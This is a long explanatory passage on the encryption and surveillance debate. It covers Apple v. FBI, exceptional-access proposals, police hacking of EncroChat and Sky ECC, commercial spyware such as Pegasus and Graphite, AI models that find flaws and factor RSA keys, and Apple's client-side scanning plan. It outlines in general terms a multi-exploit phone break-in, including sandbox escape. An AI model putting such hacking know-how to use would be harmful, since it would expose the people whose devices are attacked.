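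Even 1,200 locked phones could involve hundreds of serious cases. But the FBI had used the wrong figure to argue for changing phones that billions of people carry, and a correct count would not have shown how many investigations failed because a phone stayed locked.

The courts' annual count of wiretaps is a better source because it covers many years. The 2015 figures on encryption come from The Intercept's *Official Tally of Wiretaps Belies Government Scare Stories About Encryption* (2016). The 2015 total and all the 2025 figures come from the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025*, the latest available.

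| | 2015 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Wiretaps authorised by state and federal judges | 4,148 | 1,735 |
| Wiretaps that encountered encryption | 13 | 525 |
| Federal wiretaps that police could not decrypt | 4 | 269 |
| State wiretaps that police could not decrypt | not given | 217 |

On this evidence, encryption was hardly a problem in 2015. An FBI spokesman replied that agents did not waste time on wiretaps they expected encryption to defeat (The Washington Times, 2016). Later figures give the FBI's warning more support. In 2025 police encountered encryption in about 30 percent of authorised wiretaps and failed to decrypt it in 93 percent of those cases. The 30 percent figure is probably too low, because prosecutors had sent no data for 329 of the wiretaps.

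These figures have limits too. A wiretap that picks up some unreadable messages may still produce useful calls, and the report does not give the number of cases that collapsed. A Federal Judicial Center study quoted by the law firm Zuckerman Spaeder found that prosecutors interpreted the reporting form differently. Encryption also may not have caused the fall in the number of wiretaps. The Drug Enforcement Administration, for example, reported 741 fewer in 2025 than in 2024, mainly because it had cleared a backlog the year before. Still, encryption was once rare in American wiretaps and is now clearly a common obstacle.

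### Apple v. FBI

On 2 December 2015 Syed Rizwan Farook and his wife, Tashfeen Malik, killed 14 people at a gathering of county health workers in San Bernardino, California. Police killed the couple later that day. The FBI had a warrant for Farook's iPhone 5c, which his employer owned, but did not know the passcode. The phone imposed delays between wrong guesses and could erase its data after ten of them.

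On 16 February 2016 a federal magistrate judge ordered Apple to help. Prosecutors had relied on the All Writs Act, a law from 1789 that lets courts issue the orders they need to make their other orders effective. Apple was to write a special version of the iPhone's software that would:

1. turn off the automatic erasure;
2. let the FBI send passcodes from a computer instead of typing them by hand;
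3. remove the delays that the software added between guesses.

The software was to run in the phone's temporary memory and check the phone's identifier, so that it would not work on any other device. The FBI needed Apple's help because an iPhone accepts system software only if Apple has signed it.

The order called for removing the safeguards that protected a short passcode, while leaving the encryption intact. The phone's hardware would still have needed about 80 milliseconds for each guess. At that speed, a computer could try all 10,000 four-digit passcodes in about 13 minutes and all one million six-digit passcodes in about 22 hours. A long passcode of random letters and numbers would still have protected the phone.

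The government stressed that it wanted to open one phone, that its user was dead and that the owner, the county, had agreed. Apple replied that the order would set a precedent, leading other police forces and foreign governments to ask for the same software, and that it would have to keep a tool that thieves wanted. It also cited the 1990s rulings that source code is speech to argue against being forced to write code it objected to. Apple was right about the precedent, since the government's legal theory would have applied to any phone that police had a warrant to search. That does not make the government's request unreasonable, because courts routinely set precedents.

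The dispute ended before a judge settled it. On 21 March, the day before a scheduled hearing, prosecutors told the court that an outside party had shown the FBI a possible way into the phone. A week later they said the method had worked and they no longer needed Apple's help. The FBI reportedly paid $900,000 for it, an early sign of the market in hacking tools. The phone held only information about Farook's work and nothing about the plot, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Race to unlock San Bernardino shooter’s iPhone was delayed* (2018). Investigators could not have known that beforehand, but the result did not help the FBI's wider case.

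Hess later worried that colleagues had concealed that they could open the phone, and that she and Comey had therefore misled Congress. The Justice Department inspector general's report, *A Special Inquiry Regarding the Accuracy of FBI Statements* (2018), found no evidence that the FBI could open the phone when Comey testified or when prosecutors first went to court, so their statements had been accurate.

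It also found that the FBI had not looked very hard. The unit in charge of the phone, which mostly handled criminal cases, did not ask outside companies for help. The head of another unit, which had classified hacking tools, knew a company that had finished almost 90 percent of a solution. He thought policy barred using his unit's techniques in criminal cases, and he contacted companies only after a managers' meeting on 11 February, five days before the court order. He said the company moved the work to the "front burner" at his request. It demonstrated the finished method on 20 March. The FBI disputed part of this account, saying that a company representative had said the company developed the method without being asked.

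The head of the first unit was unhappy when the method arrived, because the case against Apple could not go on. Hess said the bureau had seen the phone as the "poster child" for its campaign. The writer Julian Sanchez concluded in an essay on the findings that Hess's suspicions were well founded. His conclusion is fair about the unit's lack of interest in another solution, but the inspector general did not find that anyone had concealed one. The FBI's leaders seem to have been sincere when they told a court that only Apple could help, but they relied on a search that had left out the people most likely to know otherwise.

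### "Keys Under Doormats"

Seven months before the court order, fifteen computer scientists published the main technical case against exceptional access, *Keys under doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015). Many of them had also worked on the 1997 report on key recovery. The group did not object to lawful surveillance itself, but asked whether companies could give governments access to messages and phones without creating serious dangers for everyone else. Their answer rests on four main premises.

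The first premise is that access would undo recent improvements in security. In a common escrow proposal, the sender's device encrypts each message's key twice, once for the recipient and once for an escrow agent. Like the plans of the 1990s, this would destroy forward secrecy, because anyone who stole the agent's private key could read every old message they had recorded. Many systems also use one key both to encrypt a message and to prove that nobody has altered it. An agency with that key could forge messages as well as read them, which might give a defendant grounds to challenge the evidence. This technical premise is very strong against any system that opens past messages.

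The second premise is that exceptional access would make software more complex, and therefore less secure. Hundreds of thousands of developers would have to add it to their products, and it would be hard to test because police would use it secretly. The NSA had found security problems in every telephone switch submitted to it that was built for lawful wiretapping. This premise is also technical, but it is less conclusive because it gives good reason to expect flaws without showing how much harm they would do. Companies also accept some extra complexity whenever they add a feature.

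The third premise, which also appeared in 1997, is that the keys would attract thieves. Security engineers normally keep such keys offline or split them among several people, but Abelson and colleagues thought the police wanted access too quickly for either precaution. They pointed to the recent theft of personnel records from the US Office of Personnel Management, an agency on which many others had relied. The danger of a single key is a technical matter, but how well an organisation would guard it and whether police could accept slower access are judgements about institutions.

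The fourth premise is that no country could keep the power to itself. If a British company's app has users in China, must it also give access to the Chinese police? Who decides which countries respect the law enough to take part? Would German companies buy a product that the American government could open? Abelson and colleagues suggested that these problems of jurisdiction might be the greatest obstacle. Assessing them requires judgements about politics and law, on which cryptographers have no special authority.

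"Keys Under Doormats" concluded that lawmakers should reject exceptional access unless someone produced a concrete proposal and answered the paper's questions about it. Putting the burden on governments was reasonable, since they had not said exactly what they wanted. But like the 1997 report, the paper did not weigh the likely damage against the crimes that access might solve. It also left open the possibility that a better design would change its conclusion.

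### Ray Ozzie's phone-unlocking scheme

Ray Ozzie, a former chief software architect at Microsoft, thought that too many experts had declared the problem impossible. He designed a scheme called CLEAR for phones that police had already seized. The *Wired* article that Columbia Engineering republished explains how it would work:

1. The phone's maker creates a pair of keys. It puts the public key on every phone and locks the private key in a secure machine inside a vault.
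2. Each new phone generates a secret PIN that can unlock it, encrypts the PIN with the public key and stores the result.
3. Police with the phone and a court order copy the encrypted PIN from the lock screen and send it to the maker.
4. Employees decrypt it in the vault and send back the PIN, which opens that phone and no other.
5. A special chip in the phone destroys itself. This freezes the contents so that nobody can tamper with them, and makes the phone permanently unusable.

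CLEAR avoids the objection about forward secrecy because a phone has to keep its owner's data readable to the owner. Ozzie replied to the concern about stolen keys that Apple already guards the keys it uses to sign software updates, and that their theft could endanger billions of people. Butler Lampson, a Turing Award winner who had worked with Ozzie at Microsoft, called the approach "completely reasonable".

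Susan Landau, one of the fifteen scientists, replied that Apple rarely uses a signing key but would use an access key constantly. An opinion article, Ars Technica's *Ray Ozzie's crypto proposal* (2018), added that the maker would have to verify requests from about 15,000 police agencies in the United States alone. Ozzie said big companies already managed keys on that scale, as Apple did when it verified thousands of app developers. But a fraudulent developer still has to get an app onto someone's phone, while a fraudulent police request might give a thief the PIN to a phone he already has.

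The cryptographer Eran Tromer found a way to arrange something like this without impersonating the police. Suppose a gang steals a banker's phone, copies its encrypted PIN to a second phone that the gang has modified, and leaves the second phone at a crime scene. The police ask the maker to unlock it, and unknowingly obtain the PIN to the banker's phone. When they enter the PIN, the modified phone sends it to the gang. Ozzie accepted that this was a flaw but thought he could fix it.

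Bellovin, Blaze and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of the CLEAR Protocol per the National Academies’ Framework*, tested the scheme against an expert committee's list of questions for such proposals. They found that a suspect could defeat it by encrypting files again with an app, and that theft of the maker's private key would expose every phone it had made. They also expected other countries to demand the same access, and many to want unlocking centres on their own soil. They judged CLEAR "a sketch of an idea", too incomplete to justify legislation.

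Four of the five reviewers had also written "Keys Under Doormats", so they had already taken a position on the question. Their assessment was still fair, because several of their answers were that nobody could tell without more detail. But Ozzie had weakened the claim that no reasonable design was possible. A thief with the maker's key would still need each victim's phone, so the key would be much less dangerous than one that opens everyone's messages remotely. Ozzie had fewer answers about other countries, and conceded that authoritarian governments might demand the same access.

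### GCHQ's silent participant

CLEAR could not open messages in transit. In November 2018 two technical directors at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, suggested a way to do so in *Principles for a More Informed Exceptional Access Debate* (Levy and Robinson, 2018). They agreed with the critics that a global key escrow system under government control would be "catastrophically dumb". They also accepted that the police could not expect access every time, and that a person at the company should carry out each request.

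Their idea relied on the messaging company's normal role of handing out users' public keys, which users seldom check. When someone joins a group chat, the company sends the newcomer's public key to the other members, and their phones start encrypting a copy of each message for the newcomer. Under the proposal, the company could add a police officer in the same way and stop the app from notifying the target, and perhaps the target's contacts. Levy and Robinson compared this to the crocodile clips that police once attached to telephone lines.

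The proposal holds up surprisingly well against the objections in "Keys Under Doormats". The officer could read only messages sent after the officer joined the chat, so the phones could still delete old keys. There would be no store of everyone's keys to steal, although hackers who took over the company's system for adding members could add themselves to chats as the police did.

The main problem with Levy and Robinson's proposal is that the app would have to deceive its users. They said that everything would remain end-to-end encrypted with one extra "end", but that end would be a police computer the users had not chosen to write to. Some apps let people compare a short code to confirm that nobody has substituted a key. These apps would have to leave the officer's key out of the check, so the users careful enough to run it would get a false result. This is hard to reconcile with Levy and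 Robinson's own principle that access should not fundamentally change the trust between a company and its users.

They wanted enough of the design to be public for experts to examine it, and did not think criminals would simply leave a service known to offer access. Barr's warning about cartels that change apps mid-conversation suggests that some would. Others would probably stay out of laziness, as many people kept using ordinary telephones after they learned about wiretaps.

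Both designs would give the police access to one target at a time, but they differ on the measures of power:

| | CLEAR | Silent participant |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of watching one more person | Police must seize a phone, and it stops working | Low once the system exists |
| Must the state choose targets? | Yes, because it needs each phone | Yes by law, but the technology sets no firm limit |
| Whose consent matters? | The phone maker's | The messaging company's |
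| Can the target detect abuse? | Usually, because the phone is missing or dead | No, if the app works as intended |

By these measures, CLEAR is a safer power to give a government than the silent participant, even though only CLEAR's cryptography needs a valuable master key.

### Treating phones and messages separately

In 2019 a working group of former officials, academics and privacy advocates, convened by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Princeton University, drew a similar distinction. Its report, *Moving the Encryption Policy Conversation Forward*, asked one side to stop arguing that nobody should look for ways to give the police access, and the other to stop arguing that the police cannot protect the public without access to everything. The report argued that no single approach would suit every technology and concentrated on phones in police custody. Bruce Schneier,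 in *More on Law Enforcement Backdoor Demands*, thought its main contribution was the idea that a way into phones should not also open communications systems.

Levy and Robinson had thought that access to seized phones might be harder to build than access to messages, because it could require changes to hardware, while a messaging company can alter its software at any time. But Carnegie's choice to start with seized phones is better for limiting abuse, because physically taking each phone is difficult.

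However, it does not deal with foreign governments. Camfield, in *Re-factoring the crypto debate*, said the Carnegie paper was dangerously centred on the United States because its examples left out activists in authoritarian countries. Such governments can easily seize phones at a protest or a border. A dissident would know that the police had the phone, but that would not protect the friends whose names were in it. American courts might supervise CLEAR well at home, but they could not stop another government from making the same demand as a condition of selling phones in its market.

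Ozzie showed his scheme to Apple, Google and Facebook, and none of them wanted to adopt exceptional access. By the end of 2020 Congress had not required it.

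## Police hacking as the alternative to backdoors

The FBI eventually opened the San Bernardino phone through an existing flaw, a method that some of the best-known critics of exceptional access had been recommending for three years. Bellovin, Blaze and their colleagues Sandy Clark and Susan Landau (2013) suggested in *Going Bright* that police exploit "naturally occurring bugs" in suspects' devices, so that companies would not have to build wiretaps into internet services. The same four researchers worked out the policy a year later in *Lawful Hacking* (Bellovin, Blaze and colleagues, 2014). They noted that the FBI already hacked suspects on a small scale, with little public or legal scrutiny, and wanted formal rules for it.

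Their argument begins with the fact that nobody knows how to write a large program without mistakes. Encryption does not help much. A National Research Council study they cite found that better use of cryptography could have fixed or avoided fewer than 15 percent of the problems in one set of official security warnings. Since the flaws will exist anyway, they argue, society can either let the police use some of them or keep them all and deliberately add more by requiring backdoors.

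### Breaking into one device

Phones and computers separate programs from one another, so police may need several exploits, which are methods of turning a flaw into access. A typical break-in goes like this:

1. The suspect opens an infected attachment or web page. The first exploit runs police code inside the program that opened it, such as a browser.
2. Browsers often run in a sandbox, which stops them from touching other files. A second exploit gets the code out.
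3. Ordinary programs cannot alter the system or most other apps. A third exploit gives the code that power.
4. The code copies messages or calls on the device itself, before encryption or after decryption, and sends them to the police.

Sometimes the first step is enough, for example to read email. But the code has to suit the suspect's device and software, and every use risks somebody noticing and reporting the flaw. Hacking can also be expensive, as the FBI found with the San Bernardino phone. A police force that has to work this way cannot watch everybody and must choose its targets, whereas only the law would make it choose if a messaging service had a built-in wiretap.

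Bellovin and colleagues listed eight open questions about their own proposal, including whether local police would have the skill to hack, whether they should buy exploits in a market where many of the other customers are criminals, and what would happen if someone captured the tools and reused them. They thought these problems were serious but preferable to making every system less secure.

### EncroChat, Sky ECC and ANOM

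The largest police hacks targeted many people at once. One target was EncroChat, which sold modified phones with an encrypted messaging app. In the spring of 2020, French police put spyware on its server and sent it to the handsets disguised as an update. The spyware copied messages directly from the phones. Reuters reported that police had been intercepting messages for months by the time the service shut down that June.

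Sky ECC was a larger service of the same kind. Investigators from Belgium, France and the Netherlands intercepted its traffic at servers in France, found a way to decrypt it and announced this in March 2021. Three months later, police revealed that the FBI had secretly run another service, ANOM, with Australian help. A hidden master key travelled with every ANOM message. This was a full backdoor, but police had created the product for criminals, so nobody else's security suffered.

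The EncroChat figures below come from Eurojust, the EU agency that coordinates prosecutors. The figures for the other two come from 2021 police announcements, so they leave out most of the later arrests.

| | EncroChat | Sky ECC | ANOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | over 60,000 | about 170,000 | over 12,000 devices |
| Material collected | 115 million conversations | hundreds of millions of messages | 27 million messages |
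| Arrests | 6,558 in three years | 48 in the first Belgian raids | over 800 |
| Seizures | about €900 million | 17 tonnes of cocaine in Belgium | $48 million, 8 tonnes of cocaine and 250 firearms |

The EncroChat operation yielded €739.7 million in cash and €154.1 million in frozen assets, according to The Hacker News (2023). Eurojust credits the operation with preventing attempted murders and other violent attacks, and convicted defendants had received a total of 7,134 years in prison. Police achieved these very large results without a law requiring companies to weaken their products.

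The EncroChat hack counts against the claim that hacking makes the state choose its targets, because French police chose a service and then hacked everyone they could reach on it. EDRi's *Mass hacking and fundamental rights* (2024), a critical essay by a guest author, reports that they collected messages from 32,000 users in 122 countries. The number of arrests is about a fifth of that, and some of those arrested may not have been users. Many of the other users were probably criminals whom the police never identified, but nobody had shown that beforehand. Computer Weekly reported that a Berlin court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether it was proportionate to intercept every EncroChat phone in Germany without concrete evidence against any individual user.

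Hacking a phone network that sells mainly to criminals is much easier to justify than hacking WhatsApp. But the technique depends on controlling a server that sends out software, and ordinary apps have such servers too. When one break-in can reach every user, the courts have to keep the operation narrow.

### Could courts use the messages?

European courts have mostly admitted the evidence, as Germany's highest criminal court did in 2022. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *EncroChat* (2024) ruling set conditions for passing such data between countries. According to heise online's *ECJ*, a prosecutor does not need a judge's approval to request data that another country has already collected. But national courts must disregard evidence that is likely to decide a case if the defendant cannot comment on it effectively, which is difficult to do because France has kept the technical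 details of its hack secret.

Two developments in late 2026 favour defendants. In October Austria's Constitutional Court ruled that Austrian courts may use chat logs from all three services only if the foreign police respected fundamental rights when collecting them, according to APA-OTS's *Verfassungsgerichtshof* (2026), a press release from a defence lawyer in the litigation. Austria's supreme court must now decide whether the police did so. In December an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice argued that people prosecuted outside France with French Sky ECC messages should in principle be able to challenge the hack before a French judge (Crimesite's *Advocaat-generaal EU-hof* (2026)). The court usually follows such opinions but does not have to. If it agrees, defendants will be able to contest the hack there even if the courts trying them will not examine it.

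### Governments that buy their spyware

France had engineers who could attack EncroChat, but governments without such engineers can buy finished hacking tools. *Mythical Beasts and where to find them* (Messieh, 2024) maps 435 companies, investors and other entities connected with this trade in 42 countries.

The best-known product is Pegasus, from the Israeli company NSO Group. It can take over a phone without the owner clicking on anything. Between June 2020 and November 2021, someone used it at least 226 times against staff of El Faro, an independent news outlet in El Salvador. The attacks became more frequent just before El Faro published major investigations. In Poland, researchers at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab found 33 intrusions into the phone of Krzysztof Brejza, who was running the main opposition party's 2019 election campaign.

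These cases show a limit to the argument about choosing targets. Having to choose targets restricts how many people a government can watch, but it doesn't stop a government that fears journalists from targeting them.

Victims have had little success in court. El Faro's staff sued NSO in California, hoping among other things to learn which client had ordered the spying. A judge dismissed the suit on 30 September 2026 because the case did not belong there (Smalley, 2026, *Judge dismisses spyware case brought by Salvadoran journalists targeted with Pegasus*). The journalists' lawyers plan to appeal. In Greece, a court convicted four executives linked to Intellexa in February 2026 over Predator, a rival to NSO's Pegasus. It had taken one of the victims, the journalist Thanasis Koukakis, almost five years to get that far. *Spied on by governments with Israeli spyware* (Rijtano, 2026) found that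 the European Parliament's 2023 proposals for victims, including a fund for legal costs, had not been implemented.

WhatsApp initially had more success against NSO, which had used WhatsApp's servers to attack about 1,400 users in 2019. A federal court found NSO liable in late 2024, and a jury awarded damages the next year. In October 2025 Judge Phyllis Hamilton permanently barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp but cut the punitive damages from $167.3 million to $4 million (CyberScoop's *Judge forbids NSO Group from targeting WhatsApp users*). NSO appealed. It had warned that such an order could "force NSO out of business", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

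In June 2026 WhatsApp accused NSO of breaking the order with new attempts to trick users into opening malicious links. Its investigator had found 23 accounts that resembled earlier NSO test accounts, but WhatsApp would not explain in detail how he found them, because spyware makers could use the explanation to hide. Hamilton ruled in October that the evidence was too thin, and that WhatsApp had taken "a calculated risk" in limiting it (Smalley (2026), in *Judge denies WhatsApp’s bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*). Apple had dropped its suit against NSO in 2024 for a similar reason. So even when a company detects abuse, it may be unable to prove it without helping the abuser avoid detection. Hamilton's ruling is still understandable, since a court can hardly punish a company on evidence it is not allowed to examine.

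### Graphite and US immigration enforcement

Paragon Solutions, another Israeli-founded company, presented itself as the ethical alternative. Its product, Graphite, can break into a phone remotely and copy encrypted messages. In early 2025 WhatsApp found that someone had used Graphite against about 90 of its users in various countries, including journalists and activists, and researchers later confirmed several Italian victims. Paragon ended its Italian contracts. *About Paragon spyware, Oxygen Forensics, and speaking in London* (Sandvik, 2026) cites a *Wired* report that the company has no technical way to know whether customers misuse the product. Paragon says that Graphite stops being effective about 12 hours after updates end.

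US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) signed a $2 million contract with Paragon in September 2024. The Biden administration paused it within weeks to check whether it complied with a 2023 executive order restricting federal use of commercial spyware that poses a security risk or that foreign governments might misuse. That December an American company bought Paragon for a reported $500 million upfront, according to Citizen Lab's *Virtue or Vice?* (2025). ICE revived the contract in August 2025. Quintin, a technologist at the EFF, argued that the sale had let ICE get around the order.

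It is unclear what happened after the contract closed on 20 January 2026. On 1 April ICE's acting director, Todd Lyons, told members of Congress that he had approved a commercial spyware tool, which he did not name, for use against fentanyl traffickers and foreign terrorist organisations. He had certified that it posed no significant security risk (NPR 2026). In May the Department of Homeland Security said that ICE had "no relationship" with Paragon or its new owner, but would not say whether agents could still use its tools (NPR's *DHS says ICE has 'no relationship' with spyware maker Paragon Solutions* (2026)).

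Senator Gary Peters asked in July how often ICE had used Graphite and whether it had targeted Americans. In his letter, published by the Senate's homeland security committee (HSGAC, 2026), he complained that staff had been requesting a briefing since December without a substantive reply. When journalists sued ICE for its records, the agency gave them 77 of 673 pages, heavily redacted, according to 404 Media's *We Sued ICE to Get Its Spyware Contract*. One page advertised Paragon's help in "minimizing the risk of exposure and attribution".

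There is no public evidence that ICE has used Graphite against journalists or protesters, and fentanyl trafficking is a good reason to seek a warrant. But lawful hacking was supposed to bring an informal practice under rules that outsiders could check, and in late 2026 the public could not tell which spyware ICE had or whom ICE had used it on. ICE's spending on Cellebrite, whose tools extract data from phones in an agency's possession, is easier to trace. *ICE Quietly Splurges Cash on Phone-Hacking Tech* (Neal, 2026) reports a five-year contract worth up to $96 million.

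### Keeping a flaw or reporting it

When police learn of a flaw in the iPhone, they can report it to Apple to be fixed or keep it secret so they can use it to hack a suspect's phone. Fixing it protects the suspect along with everyone else, while keeping it secret leaves all iPhone users exposed, including other police officers. An agency responsible for both catching criminals and preventing crime therefore has a conflict of interest each time it learns of a flaw.

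The danger became obvious in 2017, when a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the NSA. One exploited a Windows flaw that the agency had reportedly used for more than five years. Microsoft had released a fix a month earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. In May, criminals used the flaw to spread WannaCry, a program that locked computers in English hospitals and many other places.

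Bellovin and colleagues proposed that police report every flaw to the manufacturer as soon as they discover it. Police could keep using the flaw in the meantime, because manufacturers take time to write a fix and users take time to install it. With a steady supply of new flaws, police would always have a few that still worked. Under the American government's weaker rule, officials from several agencies decide in private whether to disclose each flaw. The White House published the terms of this process in 2017.

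Either rule works better for flaws officials find themselves than for tools they buy. The FBI said it could not put the San Bernardino method through the government's review process because it had not bought the technical details. A company such as Paragon has a strong incentive to keep those details from its customers, since a flaw soon becomes worthless once it is reported. An effective disclosure rule would therefore have to cover purchases, and police would probably pay more and get less in return.

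### What AI does to the supply of flaws

The disclosure compromise depends on a gap between finding flaws and fixing them, and AI is changing the speed of both. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026) reported more than 100,000 new software vulnerabilities that year by mid-November. The security firm VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4 percent, but because the total doubled, the number of exploited flaws rose to about 1,400, from fewer than 700 the year before.

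In April 2026 Anthropic decided that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too good at hacking for general release. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their own software first. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but a less clear gain in finding them. Skill at exploiting flaws is useful to a spy agency, which may have a list of flaws but too few people who can turn them into working tools.

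The restriction gave defenders some time. Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public in June, with safeguards against misuse. In November Moonshot, a Chinese company, published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, so anyone can run it without the company's supervision. Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from the training data, but the model still scored 81 percent on a hacking test, compared with 33 percent for its predecessor, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026).

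Flaws have been fixed more slowly than they have been found. VulnCheck examined Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI and counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers (Infosecurity Magazine, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, November 2026). Large companies can move faster. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October, more than in any full year before 2026 (Krebs on Security, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*, October 2026).

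AI has also helped break old keys. The record for the largest RSA challenge number publicly factored stood at 829 bits from 2020 until September 2026, when it was broken twice in 16 days. Eric Lu, of the company Cognition, reached 862 bits with an AI coding agent, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic reached 896 with Claude. The agents adapted existing free software to run on graphics processors and used machines that would otherwise have been idle, but they did not discover new mathematics. Weis said that many organisations with large data centres could now break 1024-bit keys, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (September 2026).

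By the standard formula for the best known method, factoring a 1024-bit number takes about 30 times as much work as factoring an 896-bit one. Factoring a 2048-bit number, the usual minimum today, takes roughly a billion times as much work as factoring a 1024-bit one. Current websites are therefore safe from this attack, but an agency that recorded traffic in the 2000s, when 1024-bit keys were normal, may now be able to read some of it. The agency would still have to choose which keys to break, but without forward secrecy, a single key could decrypt years of one server's traffic.

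These developments support two different forecasts. In one, hacking becomes cheap. If a model can build in an afternoon a hacking tool that used to take a specialist months, a local police force can hack suspects without hiring anyone, and a poor dictatorship can do what once required a contract with NSO. The expense that forced states to choose their targets would shrink, as it did when police began tracking phones instead of following cars.

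In the other, defenders win because a company can search its own source code before it ships the product, and fixing a flaw once protects all its users. Secret stockpiles of flaws would also lose value as other people used models to find the same ones.

Both are likely to be partly right, for different devices. Apple, Google and Microsoft can find flaws with AI and send out fixes automatically, so new phones may become harder to break into. Old phones, cheap routers and software maintained by a few volunteers will fall further behind, leaving the people who depend on them more exposed. Better-protected phones would help journalists at El Faro, but they would also take away the police's existing way in. That access made it reasonable to refuse police a backdoor, so governments would have a better argument for demanding one if it were lost.

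## Scanning messages on the user's own device, 2021 to 2026

Police need a suspect before they can hack a device, and when people share images of child sexual abuse, the police often have no suspect until a company reports one. For more than a decade, companies such as Facebook and Google have searched the pictures on their servers. They report what they find to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American clearinghouse that passes reports to police around the world. End-to-end encryption stops these searches. Client-side scanning would move them to the user's own device, where software would check content before encryption or after decryption.

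Supporters see this as a way out of the old dispute, because the company would hold no key and ideally nothing would leave the phone unless the software found something illegal. Opponents reply that encryption gives little privacy if software has already inspected the message.

### Known images and new ones

Scanning software can recognise an image in two ways. The first is perceptual hashing, which reduces a picture to a short fingerprint, called a hash, that stays nearly the same if someone resizes or recompresses the picture. NCMEC and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) keep lists of hashes of images that their staff have confirmed as illegal. A company can check its users' pictures against these lists without possessing the illegal images. This method finds only copies of images already on the lists.

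The second is a machine-learning classifier, a program trained on examples to estimate whether a picture belongs to a category. It can flag new images. Similar programs search text for signs of grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online to abuse them. Child-protection groups want companies to look for new material as well as known images, because a child whose abuse began last week will not appear on any list.

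### Apple's design

In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones in the United States would search for known abuse images among the photos their owners were uploading to iCloud, its storage service. Owners could avoid the search by turning off the uploads. The system was to work like this:

1. Apple would take hashes that at least two child-protection organisations, under different governments, had both supplied. It would "blind" them, which means scrambling them with a secret number, and put the resulting table on every phone.
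2. Before uploading a photo, the phone would calculate its NeuralHash, a 96-bit perceptual hash.
3. The hash would lead to one row of the table. The phone would use that row to lock a "voucher" containing a low-resolution copy of the photo, and upload the two together. It would do this for every photo, without learning whether any of them matched.
4. Apple's server could open a voucher's outer layer only if the photo matched a hash on the list.
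5. It could open the inner layer, and see the copies, only after about 30 matches from the same account.
6. Apple would check the copies with a second, secret hash. An employee would then look at them, close the account if they were illegal and report it to NCMEC.

To see how the blinding works with ordinary numbers, suppose Apple's secret is 4 and the list contains the hash 6, so the table on the phone contains 4 × 6 = 24. For a photo whose hash is also 6, the phone picks a random number, say 5, sends Apple 5 × 6 = 30 and locks the voucher with 5 × 24 = 120. Apple multiplies 30 by its secret and gets 120, which opens the voucher. If the photo's hash were 7 and led to the same row, the phone would send 35 and still lock the voucher with 120, but Apple would calculate 140 and learn nothing. Like Dual_EC, the real system used points on an elliptic curve, so that nobody could find the secret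 by division.

The threshold relied on a method called secret sharing. Two points are enough to determine a straight line, but one is not, because countless lines pass through it. If the key is the height at which a line crosses the vertical axis, and each matching voucher reveals one point on the line, Apple needs two matches to find the key. Replacing the line with a suitable curve raises the requirement to 30 matches.

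Apple said it had tested NeuralHash on 100 million ordinary images and found three false matches. To be safe, it assumed a higher rate of one in a million. At that rate, someone with a million innocent photos would have one false match on average. If the errors were independent, the chance of 30 false matches would be about one in 10<sup>33</sup>. They would not be fully independent, since people take many nearly identical pictures of the same scene, but accidental errors were still unlikely to get many people into trouble.

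### The collisions and the withdrawal

Errors could also be deliberate. The iPhone's software already contained a version of NeuralHash, and less than two weeks after the announcement a developer showed how to extract it. Within hours, a researcher had made an image of grey noise with the same hash as a photo of a dog. In principle, someone could send an enemy 30 harmless-looking pictures that matched the list.

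The attacker would first need the hash of a listed image. The blinding hid these hashes, but anyone who had such an image could calculate its hash. The false pictures would then have to get past the second hash and the human reviewer. Apple also said that the extracted version was not the final one. The collisions therefore did not show that Apple would report innocent people, but they suggested that offenders could use similar techniques to alter illegal pictures until they no longer matched. Neither the threshold nor the reviewers would catch those pictures.

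Apple had no comparable technical safeguard against government demands to search for other material. It promised to refuse such requests, but its customers would have had to rely on that promise in every country where Apple sells phones. Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022, when it announced optional end-to-end encryption for iCloud photos, a feature that a British access order later targeted. In 2023 Erik Neuenschwander, who was responsible for user privacy at Apple, said that scanning everyone's private data could lead to a "slippery slope" and create new openings for thieves, much as Apple's critics had argued in 2021.

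### "Bugs in Our Pockets"

In October 2021, fourteen researchers published the fullest technical criticism, *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson et al., 2021). Many of them had also written the reports of 1997 and 2015. They accepted that Apple had used some of the best talent in the field, but concluded that it had still not produced a secure and trustworthy system and that nobody else was likely to.

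Abelson and colleagues mainly argue that client-side scanning is "bulk intercept, albeit automated and distributed". They are right if the test is whether the state must choose targets, because a wiretap begins with a suspect and this software would search everybody. Supporters can object that a spy agency tapping a cable gets a copy of everything, while Apple would have seen almost nothing. That difference matters for people whose photos match nothing, but an agency that searches a cable for keywords also shows its analysts only the results, and few people would deny that it is watching the cable.

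They also argued that the search would expand. Unlike an antivirus program, a scanner works against the phone's owner, who cannot tell from a list of hashes what the pictures show. Only a policy would stop officials from adding other images, and a software update could extend the search from pictures to text. European governments were already discussing terrorism and organised crime along with child abuse. The argument is partly a prediction about politics, but it has some precedent. Companies first matched hashes on their servers to find child abuse, and in 2016 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube agreed to share hashes of terrorist propaganda. Many people would welcome that extension, which is one reason further extensions would be hard to resist.

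Another objection is that phones have security flaws, so criminals, foreign states or an abusive partner could use a scanner for their own ends. Critics also object that a scanner could search notes and photos the owner never meant to send, which no earlier proposal for reading encrypted messages would have done. This point applies less to Apple's plan, which covered only photos being uploaded to iCloud.

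### What encryption does to abuse reports

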